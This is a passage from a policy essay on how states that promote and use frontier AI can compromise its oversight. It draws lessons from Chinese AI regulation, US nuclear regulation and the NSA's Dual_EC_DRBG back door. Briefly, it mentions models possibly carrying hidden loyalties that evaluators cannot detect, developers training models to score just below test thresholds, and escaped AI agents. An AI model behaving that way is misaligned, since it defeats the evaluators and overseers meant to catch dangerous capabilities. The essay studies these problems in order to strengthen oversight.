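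Companies register for CAICT's tests and can receive certificates, so a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to register. CAICT also works for a ministry whose main job is to develop industry. But AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that CAICT has expanded its tests to include frontier risks.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of frontier-risk tests that the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences released in February 2026. In August, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed an important threshold. Concordia calls itself independent, but it also works with the industry it assesses. It and Z.ai wrote a framework for managing the risks of published model weights, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*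 (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

That framework may partly address an outside criticism. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers, including Zhipu, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* later found that no Chinese signatory had kept the promise, though it called compliance patchy worldwide.

None of these groups appears able to stop a launch. According to Asia Society, the people who can test a frontier model have no power over its release, and the regulators who do have that power lack the specialists to test it. The CAC may consult the testers privately, but no public document shows that a frontier-risk test result changed a filing decision.

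### Promotion and government use

Local governments treat AI model approvals as an economic achievement. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) reports that the city has more than 200 approved models, 30% of the national total. Beijing's own cyberspace office does the first review of those models. Shanghai subsidises companies that rent computing power, pay to use other firms' models or buy training data, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026).

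Governments also use the models. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within weeks local governments across China announced that they had installed it. Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "digital employees" that ran on DeepSeek, for tasks such as correcting official documents and handling residents' requests. Central ministries have said less about their own use. In October 2025 the CAC, which also approves models, and the national planning commission issued guidelines for public bodies on adopting large models. They told officials to treat models as assistants, guard against invented answers and keep state secrets out of them.

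The evidence on security uses is weaker. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in purchasing records of the Chinese military and related organisations, but Reuters couldn't verify those records. Zerkalo.az's *Китай разворачивает новую систему кибербезопасности на базе ИИ* reports that teams from 151 organisations searched for vulnerabilities and detected attacks in national trials of AI for cyber defence.

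The best-documented case of AI in policing predates modern chatbots. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. The app and the database behind it flagged lawful behaviour to officers, such as using a lot of electricity or avoiding the front door. China says its measures in Xinjiang are lawful and prevent terrorism.

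Some of the evidence about state use of language models comes from the models' developers. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help plan surveillance tools. One tool would have tracked the travel of Uyghurs whom the authorities considered high-risk. OpenAI didn't know whether anyone had built it. OpenAI competes with Chinese developers, and outsiders can't check the conversations.

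### Duties to help the security services

Chinese law requires companies to help the security services as well as the regulator.

- **The National Intelligence Law (2017)** requires every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep what they learn about it secret.
- **The Cybersecurity Law (2017)** requires companies that run networks to give technical support to the police and state security agencies.
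- **The Data Security Law (2021)** requires organisations to cooperate when those agencies collect data for an investigation or to protect national security.
- **Rules on software flaws (2021)** require makers of network products to report a newly discovered flaw to the industry ministry within two days.

As AI finds more software flaws, the rules on disclosing them matter more. In the United States, an agency that finds a flaw decides with other agencies whether to disclose it. In China, a company must tell the state about a flaw in its own product, often before it has a fix. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that organizations working with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, could see these reports.

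Chinese officials reply that the intelligence law also requires agencies to respect people's rights, and that China doesn't ask companies to break foreign law to collect data abroad. Critics answer that companies have no independent court to protect them from an agency's demands, and that the duty of secrecy would prevent them from warning their customers. There seems to be no public record of an agency using these laws to get a model's weights or its users' conversations, or of a developer refusing, so it is unclear how often the state makes the demands the laws allow.

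### The conflict argument without separate roles

Chinese officials don't present these roles as conflicting. The Foreign Ministry says China gives equal weight to AI development and security, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that policymakers generally see AI as powerful but governable through standards, regulation and state oversight. On this view, a state that directs both the industry and its regulators can correct either quickly. Chinese officials can also point out that the United States gave much of its testing to an intelligence agency.

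China wants its developers to beat American ones, yet it makes their chatbots pass a test of political content before release, contrary to the conflict argument that a state will be lenient with models it needs. The Party wants an obedient model whether it is overseeing, promoting or using it, so its roles don't conflict over political content. They do conflict over dangerous capabilities, because a demanding test could delay a model that China wants in its competition with the United States. The filing process has no such test. This is consistent with the conflict argument, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was also built to control information and may lack people who can test for anything else.

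The adoption of DeepSeek also fits this pattern, but only loosely. Local governments installed R1 in February 2025, and CAICT's ratings came out in July. Officials may have tested the model privately before installing it. If they didn't, the state began relying on the model before testing it.

The Chinese state has been willing to damage technology firms it promotes. In 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company and national champion, days before it was due. *Local detours on a narrow path* attributes this to pressure from central authorities after the company's founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulation. But a regulator that acts on such instructions can't be relied on to intervene when its superiors want a product launched.

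China is not publicly known to have softened a safety finding, but such a case would be hard to discover. A Chinese developer is unlikely to sue the security services the way Anthropic sued the Pentagon, and no opposition legislator can demand the CAC's files.

Published weights partly make up for this secrecy. Some of the most detailed public evidence on Chinese models' hacking abilities comes from the American and British units' tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Such evidence would largely disappear if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights. China introduced export controls on AI in autumn 2026, but AI Safety in China concluded in October that the controls wouldn't end open-weight releases.

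## Nuclear power and encryption as earlier tests

The United States has twice before had to oversee a technology that it also wanted to promote or exploit. Archives, leaks and official inquiries now show much of what happened inside the agencies. From 1954 to 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. In 2006 NIST, which now houses the US evaluation unit, approved a random-number generator that the NSA had supplied and whose output the NSA could probably predict.

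### One agency for reactors and their safety

The 1954 Atomic Energy Act opened nuclear power to private companies. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to keep making weapons, encourage a commercial industry and protect the public from that industry's hazards. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over reactor licensing, Congress acted less from a need for electricity than from fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead.

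The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) offered companies research in its laboratories, subsidies, and seven years' free use of government-owned fuel. It also decided whether their reactors were safe enough to build. One commissioner, Willard Libby, said in 1955 that "our great hazard" was that unnecessary regulation would kill the industry at birth.

In January 1956 a group of utilities under Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's panel of outside experts found too little information to be sure that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the commission was still considering the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commission refused to show the panel's report to the governor of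 Michigan, offered it to its congressional oversight committee only in confidence, and then granted the permit. Congress reacted in 1957 by requiring the panel's reports on reactor applications to be public. In 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted, though no significant radiation escaped from the plant.

By the late 1960s reactors were so large that a melted core might break through the containment building. Safety therefore depended on emergency cooling systems, which nobody had tested under realistic conditions. The AEC was building a reactor in Idaho to test them, but it diverted money from that project and other safety research to breeder development, despite complaints from its regulatory staff and the expert panel.

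Small preliminary tests of emergency reactor cooling in Idaho went badly in late 1970 and early 1971. Researchers heated a nine-inch mock core, let its cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. Real cores were 12 feet long and differed in other ways, so the tests didn't prove that real systems would fail, and later experiments were more reassuring. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to keep the results from the public and even from its congressional committee. At the time, it was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor, and utilities were demanding faster licences. The AEC issued temporary cooling rules before its task force had finished studying the problem. Public hearings on those rules later took 135 days, filled more than 22,000 pages and led to small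 but important changes.

The Idaho tests support half of the complementarity argument. The government wanted reactors and paid for tests that found a possible fault, but its enthusiasm then gave it a reason to hide the result. The AEC was still strict in some areas. Its regulators imposed some requirements over the industry's protests, and in 1971 it proposed cutting permitted radioactive releases from plants about a hundredfold.

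### Why Congress split the AEC

The AEC first tried to separate its functions internally. It appointed a director of regulation in 1961 and moved the regulatory staff to a different location in 1963, but the same five commissioners still supervised both sides. In 1971 a new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry not to expect the AEC to fight its "political, social, and commercial battles". By then, public trust was low, and critics often cited the AEC's two roles.

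The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the bill that split the Atomic Energy Commission, showed how small the commission's regulatory side was.

| | Regulation | Total | Regulation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on civilian reactor development and regulation, 1969 | $9 million | $239 million | 3.8% |
| The same, 1974 | $54 million | $386 million | 14% |
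| AEC staff, 1974 | 1,400 | 7,439 | 19% |
| AEC technical facilities, 1974 | $1.7 million | $9.7 billion | 0.02% |

Regulation's share of spending almost quadrupled in the five years before the split, so Congress and the AEC could strengthen the regulators without creating a new agency. But the regulators still had no research staff of their own. The 54 people who managed reactor safety research worked for the development side, and contractors did the research, mostly in AEC laboratories. To find out whether emergency cooling worked, regulators had to rely on colleagues whose main job was to develop reactors.

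The committee wanted the split to end the conflict between regulation and promotion. Nixon, after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster. His administration's bill would have kept the old regulatory structure and left the new agency dependent on outside researchers. The committee instead gave the agency its own research office, let the heads of its main programs report directly to the commissioners, and required prompt public reports of abnormal events at plants. The final law, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 93-438* (1974), declared that the separated functions needed adequate technical and other resources.

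### How independent the new regulator became

The NRC opened in January 1975. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) describes how it survived efforts to dismantle it in the early 1980s. According to the NRC's own historians, development priorities were less likely to override its safety judgments than those of the AEC's regulators. This is plausible because the NRC's commissioners no longer had a breeder program to protect, but the claim comes from the agency itself.

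In March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny investigated the accident. It found that the promotional attitude of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) persisted in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. This isn't very surprising, since nearly all of the NRC's first staff came from the AEC.

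In 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection, but let the plant run until February 2002. Soon afterwards, workers discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner money had strongly influenced the delay.

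The split also did not protect the NRC from the president. In 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson. The evidence suggests that the split made the regulator more independent of the government's own reactor program but did much less to protect it from the industry or the White House.

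### A generator with a hidden key

Computers need numbers that nobody can guess, for example to make the secret keys that protect a bank's website. A computer gathers a little unpredictability from its hardware, and a random-number generator uses it to produce as many numbers as the software needs. The generator follows fixed steps, so anyone who learns its internal state can predict everything it will produce. Software sends some of these numbers openly over the internet and turns others into secret keys, so nobody should be able to work out the keys from the numbers they can see.

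Dual_EC_DRBG uses two public constants, *P* and *Q*, which are points on an elliptic curve. A computer can easily multiply such a point by a whole number to get another point, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the result to the number. In each round, the generator starts with a secret number *s* and does two things:

1. It calculates *s* × *Q* and outputs most of the digits of that point's first coordinate.
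2. It calculates *s* × *P* and uses that point's first coordinate as the next secret number.

The person who chose the constants could have picked a secret number *d* and set *P* = *d* × *Q*. That person could then reconstruct *s* × *Q* from an output and multiply it by *d*. Since *d* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × (*d* × *Q*) = *s* × *P*, the result gives the generator's next secret number, which is enough to predict all later outputs.

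To illustrate the trick with ordinary numbers, let *Q* be 5 and *d* be 3, so *P* is 15. If *s* is 4, the output is 20 and the next secret number is 60. The insider multiplies 20 by 3 and also gets 60. With ordinary numbers, anyone could divide 20 by 5 to find *s*, but the elliptic curve makes that division impractical, so only someone who knows *d* can predict the next number.

In its most common version, the generator drops 16 of the 256 bits in each output, so the insider has to try at most 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possibilities and compare them with later output, which a computer can do quickly. If the generator dropped half the bits, there would be 2¹²⁸ possibilities, far too many to try.

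### How it got into the standard, and out again

Kelsey, who co-wrote the standard at NIST, confirmed in a talk, *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015), that the NSA had supplied the generator and that NIST relied on the agency for expertise in elliptic curves. In an early draft, he had marked "the limit of my competence" and asked for help, including from the NSA. NIST had some reason to trust the agency, which had contributed widely used algorithms and, in the 1970s, had helped strengthen an encryption standard against an attack that academics didn't publish until about 1990.

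*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces an email exchange from October 2004 in which Kelsey asked where *Q* came from. Don Johnson, who worked on the draft for a private security firm, answered that *Q* was essentially a public key made from a random private key. He added that the designers could have generated *Q* in a standard way, which would have made it much harder for them to know a number like *d*. But he said the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

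Niels Ferguson, a cryptographer at Microsoft, reported the possible back door to a standards committee in 2005. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification. In 2006, other researchers showed that the output was measurably biased. Dropping many more bits from the output was the obvious remedy and would also have closed the back door, but NIST published the standard that June without this change. The standard included an open procedure for choosing new points, but Kelsey says nobody seems to have used it.

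The United States also promoted Dual_EC_DRBG abroad. In 2003, 19 of the 24 voting countries approved an international draft on random numbers that did not include it. The US delegation objected to the whole document and submitted a 153-page American text that did. The 2005 international standard included the generator.

Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow publicly described the possible back door in August 2007. NIST kept the generator, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or would ever have them.

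In September 2013 The New York Times, The Guardian and ProPublica reported on classified documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to the Times, NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness, and in them the agency called its lobbying for the standard "a challenge in finesse". That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default in RSA's software. RSA denied knowingly accepting a flawed product.

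NIST advised everyone to stop using the random-number generator in September 2013, when about 70 government vendors were still using it, according to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014). NIST dropped it from the draft of a revised standard in April 2014 and finished the revision in 2015. Outside experts who reviewed NIST's process blamed the weak standard on a lack of in-house expertise and too much trust in the NSA, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*.

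The reviewers recommended that NIST could still ask for the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess it and reject it. The Register (2014) quotes this recommendation but summarised the reviewers' advice more strongly, as a call for NIST to cut ties with the NSA. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA, so it couldn't have cut ties completely. NIST promised to name NSA co-authors, publish and answer all formal comments, and hire more cryptographers. Kelsey thought new procedures would mostly not be enough without more independent expertise and a change in NIST's culture.

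### Evidence of intent

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Whoever knows *d* can predict the generator | Proven mathematically |
| The NSA supplied the generator and chose its points in secret | NIST's co-author confirms it |
| The NSA blocked a safer way of choosing *Q* | Johnson's email, written at the time by someone involved |
| The NSA built the back door deliberately and kept *d* | Strong inference from the NSA's conduct and press accounts of classified memos; nobody has published *d* |
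| The NSA used it to read messages | No public proof |

It is hard to explain why the NSA would block a harmless procedure, promote a generator thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and reportedly pay a company to make it the default. Each piece of evidence could still have an innocent explanation. The agency may have classified things out of habit, and it may simply have wanted its existing devices certified. A March 2007 revision is also suspicious, because it removed an obstacle to exploiting the back door. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a website by critics of the standard, explains that the back door in the first version was difficult to exploit when a program mixed extra input into the generator.

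Even with *d*, an eavesdropper couldn't have broken every product easily. Project Bullrun notes that the basic description of the attack is too simple, because products revealed different amounts of output and some contained bugs.

The NSA also couldn't keep such a weakness for itself. In December 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed that someone had secretly altered the software in its firewalls. The firewalls used Dual_EC_DRBG with Juniper's own *Q*, and the intruder had replaced that *Q* with a different one. Whoever chose the new *Q* could have used it to read customers' encrypted traffic.

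### How the conflicts affected oversight

The AEC shows how a budget can weaken oversight without anyone suppressing a finding. By funding breeder reactors before the cooling tests, the commissioners put off having an awkward result to report. Money had a different effect on encryption. NIST's approval gave the random-number generator credibility, and the reported payment to RSA then put it into products whose customers had never chosen it.

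Secrecy helped the NSA more than it helped the AEC. News of the Idaho tests came out within months, but Johnson's email stayed private for almost ten years. The NSA could cite classification to avoid explaining how it had chosen the points, and NIST's staff accepted this as an answer.

NIST and the NSA were separate agencies with different missions, so legal separation alone did not prevent the failure. NIST had the authority to reject the generator but lacked the staff to judge it confidently. The AEC had the reverse problem in 1956, because its expert panel understood the breeder's risks but the commissioners could overrule the panel.

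### How far nuclear power resembles AI

The Atomic Energy Commission's motives would be familiar to today's AI officials. It wanted to beat foreign rivals and feared that regulation would drive away investment, and it spent far more on promotion than on safety. A minister could face a similar conflict if an AI developer they were courting got a bad test result.

But the AEC knew more about reactors than the utilities did, because the government had developed the technology, owned the fuel and ran the laboratories. The AEC often had the information it needed but gave other aims priority. Private developers own AI models and know them best, so an evaluation unit may lack information as well as political support. The AEC could also refuse a licence, which most evaluation units can't do.

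The US military's use of AI creates a conflict that nuclear regulators largely avoided. The government made plutonium for weapons in its own reactors, so a strict decision about a power plant near Detroit would have had little effect on the armed forces. Both the military and the public use Claude and its competitors, so restricting a model could directly affect military operations.

AI also changes much faster than reactors did. The hearings on emergency cooling lasted about a year and a half. In that time, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow roughly fourteenfold at the rate the British institute estimated in February 2026. Regulators also have time to reconsider a reactor, because it takes years to build and, unlike published weights, stays where it is.

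Nuclear power, like frontier AI, had few suppliers. Four companies built most American power reactors in the 1970s. A utility that disliked their terms could build a coal plant instead, but an agency that needs the best model for finding software flaws may have only one or two choices.

### How far encryption resembles AI

The NSA now judges frontier models by a secret threshold, and NIST plays only a small consulting role. NIST has less say than it did in 2006, when it could at least formally reject the random number generator the NSA proposed, Dual_EC_DRBG. Government purchasing also influences companies in both cases. Companies included Dual_EC_DRBG in their products partly to get certification, just as AI developers may accept government tests to win contracts.

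The NSA's role in AI is different, though, because private companies build frontier models, whereas the agency supplied the generator. The agency is therefore more likely to be tempted to keep secret the software flaws that a model finds than to plant a flaw in the model.

Outsiders also had a much better chance of finding the problem in the generator than they would have of finding one in a frontier AI model. They could read the whole algorithm, and a few cryptographers discovered the back door years before Snowden's leak. The weights of the most capable American models are secret, and even a researcher who has a model's weights can't read its goals from them. The NSA could have shown that it had no hidden key by using an open procedure to choose *Q*, but AI developers have no comparable way to prove that a model has no hidden loyalty.

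The generator was also easier to replace than a frontier model would be. The same NIST standard included three faster generators, so a software company could switch easily. An agency that has built its work around one model may have to retrain staff and accept worse results if it changes supplier.

Dual_EC_DRBG stayed in NIST's standard for almost eight years before NIST moved to delete it. Developers replace frontier models within months, so a fault planted in one might do harm for less time, but outsiders would also have only months to find it. The harm could last longer if the developer carried the fault into the next model.

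## Ways to keep oversight separate from state benefit

NIST's approval of the NSA's random number generator showed that an overseer needs more than its own office. It also needs secure funding and staff who can judge the evidence for themselves.

### A statute and a protected budget

A statute would stop a commerce secretary from closing the US centre or rewriting its tasks after an unwelcome finding. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would establish the centre within NIST by statute. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the present budget, and let the centre hire up to 15 experts at salaries as high as the vice-president's. The director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and exchange staff with similar institutes in friendly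 countries. Within 180 days, the centre would have to publish a definition of the models it covers.

The bill protects the centre's existence much better than its independence. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term. Publishing evaluations would be optional, so officials could repeat their June instruction to stop. The centre's listed activities include ensuring continued American leadership in AI, so one body would both promote and oversee the technology, an arrangement Congress used for nuclear power before 1974. The law would also lapse after five years, so the centre would need to stay on good terms with whoever could renew it.

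Under the bill, the centre could not publish information from a developer without that developer's consent, and no government body could use the information to regulate the developer's related activities. This would encourage developers to be frank. But if a developer told the centre about a dangerous fault, a regulator would have to find separate evidence before acting.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. At $250,000 per employee, $20 million would pay for 80 people with nothing left for computing, and $100 million would pay for 400. Neither sum would be guaranteed, because Congress authorises spending in one law and provides the money in another, usually a year at a time.

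A protected budget would fund the centre for several years at once, but a unit that tests badly would keep its funding too. More seriously, a president can ignore the protection. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, found several times that the administration had unlawfully withheld money Congress had provided. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) adds that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. One of them, *Slaughter*, arose from Trump's dismissal of a Federal Trade Commissioner.

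Congress could place an evaluator outside the executive branch, as the Foundation for American Innovation proposes. The Government Accountability Office is a good model, since its head serves a single 15-year term and the president can't dismiss him. But Congress can, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. An evaluator set up this way could test a model and publish the result, but somebody else would have to order a recall.

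### Who sets the threshold and who applies it

Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director both set the threshold for a covered frontier model and decide which models exceed it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu warns that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch an error. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres, which universities and nonprofits run for the government, as assessors. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Because their agreements restrict outside work, the centres don't depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

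The plan would be better at catching technical mistakes than conflicts of interest. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors these centres. Another candidate, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, has long done research for the NSA. It would have to tell its own customer if it found that the NSA had set the threshold to get early use of more models.

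Another assessor would also use up part of a 30-day window. Liu replies that the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff, which answers the worry about money better than the worry about time. The assessors could save time by checking the benchmark and a sample of past decisions twice a year, instead of checking every model before release.

Liu's other, simpler proposal is for NIST to consult the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. One criterion might be that it runs systems whose failure would endanger lives. Officials who objected to the French hospital group in the Larkfield example would then have to explain which criterion it failed. Published criteria might help an attacker guess who has a powerful model, but the government could still keep the partners'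 names secret.

Tillipman would take the decision away from the NSA. The civilian centre would publish the standard, and accredited assessors would test models against it in secure facilities. The NSA would contribute what it knows about threats through a confidential annex. Critics may object that spies would target a single institution with early access to every frontier model, and that companies would try to capture it. Tillipman's answer is to divide the testing among several assessors under common rules, which limits the damage from one captured assessor but gives thieves more places to steal a model from.

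She published her plan in June, before reports that the centre's senior officials would answer to the White House. If they do, moving the decision from the NSA to the centre would separate it from intelligence work but not from promotion. Outsiders would still have a public standard to compare with the government's decisions.

The same separation would help when the government buys models. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a draft General Services Administration contract clause that would let the government test suppliers' models for bias, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chose. Suppliers can't prepare for an open-ended test, and the government could use one to punish a firm. An outside standards body could set the list of test subjects before bidding starts.

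### Public methods, secret questions

A government can publish its rules for testing without publishing the test. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that export controls on chips already use public measures such as processor speed. For frontier models, developers could use a public measure of computing power or capability to know whether to expect a review, while the review itself stayed classified. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the June order with drug approval and vehicle safety, where governments publish criteria and keep records that courts can eventually examine.

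In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) propose three levels of disclosure. The public would get ratings, the developer would also get confidential findings, and cleared officials would get the details of dangerous capabilities. They want these boundaries settled before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more over time when nobody has set a limit. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

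The main risk of a public threshold is that a developer will train a model to score just below it. Secret questions make this harder. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about two-thirds. More worryingly, models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Scale published these results but withheld the test data from developers.

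But Scale has conflicts of interest as an examiner. It sells to AI developers and the Pentagon, and Meta, which trains frontier models, bought 49% of it in 2025.

### Outside assessors

Under the White House accord, each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who is too strict may lose the client. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that a federal clearinghouse accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and decide which auditor examines which company. An auditor would then have little to gain from pleasing a particular developer. But participation would be optional, so the developer with the most to hide could stay out. The government could require participation in its contracts with developers, but that would again give it a say in the audit as a customer.

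In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which US brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling in the United States. Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

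Nguyen and colleagues compare the risk to that of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when the firms that issued securities paid for the ratings. They therefore propose that only money from outside the industry should fund decisions about what counts as "safe". Developers would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions such as RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, would run the tests. Each developer would commit money and access together for several years, including access to internal models, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

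The assessors differ in whom they can afford to offend.

| Assessor | Independence from developers | Independence from the state |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA | High, though it wants their models | None |
| The US centre | Moderate; developers can end its access | Low; its officials reportedly answer to the White House |
| Federally funded research centre | High; it takes little or no money from them | Low; the Defense Department sponsors it |
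| Auditor hired by the developer | Low | Fairly high, unless it also wants government work |
| Auditor assigned by a clearinghouse | Moderate; the industry as a whole pays | Depends on who runs the clearinghouse |
| Evaluator that answers to the legislature | High, if a law guarantees access | High from the executive, lower from the majority party |
| An ally's evaluation unit | Moderate; it usually needs consent | High, though its own government has interests too |

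Every assessor in the table depends on somebody, so a government would do better to use two with different sources of funding. If a federally funded centre and an assigned auditor tested the same model separately, a developer or a minister who wanted to hide a fault would have to influence both. Testing twice costs more, and few people are qualified to do it. The two assessors might also use the same tools and miss the same fault.

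### Rules for the state's own use

Even an impartial test of a model won't show how a police force uses it. Public inventories of government AI help because legislators and journalists can't ask about a system they don't know exists. The GAO used agencies' inventories to show that uses of generative AI across 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

Compliance has been poor in Britain and hard to check in the United States. The British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the government's register of algorithms had only 33 entries that January, though ministers had made registration compulsory for central departments. Most US agencies published plans for complying with the current rules in September and October 2025, according to Langevin. The General Services Administration didn't disclose in its plan whether it had waived any safeguards. The Labor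 Department expected to grant no waivers, but its impact assessments don't appear to be public. A small agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., also expected to grant none, although it was still writing its procedures.

Even with a plan, an agency may use a system before doing the required work. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's inventory listed Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app that immigration officers use on people they stop, as both "high-impact" and in use. Wired reported that ICE had not finished the app's impact assessment, which the rules require before deployment. Agencies had until April to document their safeguards, so ICE may be able to argue that it missed no deadline.

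Inventories can also help criminals avoid detection. A government can keep sensitive entries in a closed register, provided an inspector from outside the agency can read it.

Limits on surveillance should cover searching data as well as buying it. A useful rule would require an agency to log every query and to get a judge's approval before asking a model to pick suspects out of the whole population's records. In emergencies, officers could start at once and seek approval within a day. The rule would slow investigations, and judges who approve nearly everything would add little protection.

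Logging searches seems to change behaviour. The FBI's searches for Americans in one foreign intelligence database fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to about 5,500 in 2024, after several years of criticism from a special court and new rules from Congress. The real fall was probably smaller, because agents had used a filtering tool whose searches the FBI hadn't counted. A government that screens people with AI should therefore define "query" broadly enough to include a model's own searches.

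These rules also need reviewers whom the government can't easily remove. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A federal judge ruled in September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them. He also dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism surveillance, leaving it without a quorum. Auditors who work for a legislature are safer from dismissal, but they can usually only recommend changes. Courts can compel changes, but only if somebody with standing brings a case.

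### Staff who move between developers and government

Rules can require former staff of AI developers to sell their shares and stay out of decisions about their old employer, but such rules are fair only if officials apply them evenly.

The White House reportedly removed Collin Burns as director of the US centre. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity for the job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Yet the White House had given David Sacks, its AI adviser until early 2026, ethics waivers to work on AI policy while he and his firm kept some related investments. An ethics office outside the White House could apply the same standard to both men and publish every waiver.

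Departing staff are harder to control. A rule might bar testers from joining a developer whose models they had examined in the previous year. Good candidates would refuse the job unless the state paid them for part of the wait. Nguyen and colleagues would also pay for students' education in return for public service, and offer evaluators stable careers so that fewer of them see the work as a route to a job at a developer. These measures would take years to produce experienced testers, so they can't replace rules for the people governments hire now.

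### What Congress may pass

The House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill by 29 votes to none in June. It also unanimously backed a voluntary national database of AI flaws. But bills that haven't become law expire when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Congress might pass Obernolte's text as part of the annual defence bill before then. Otherwise he will have to introduce it again.

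He and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have also drafted a broader bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would establish the centre in law, require independent audits of frontier systems, and override many state AI laws. Another proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. This requirement would have been useful during the months when officials knew more about escaped agents than legislators did.

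Democrats won both chambers in November. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects them to resist overriding state laws, which would remove much of what the industry stood to gain from the Obernolte–Trahan draft. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards from NIST, independent audits before release, and mandatory incident reports. Her plan is hard to reconcile with Obernolte's ban on using developers' information to regulate them.

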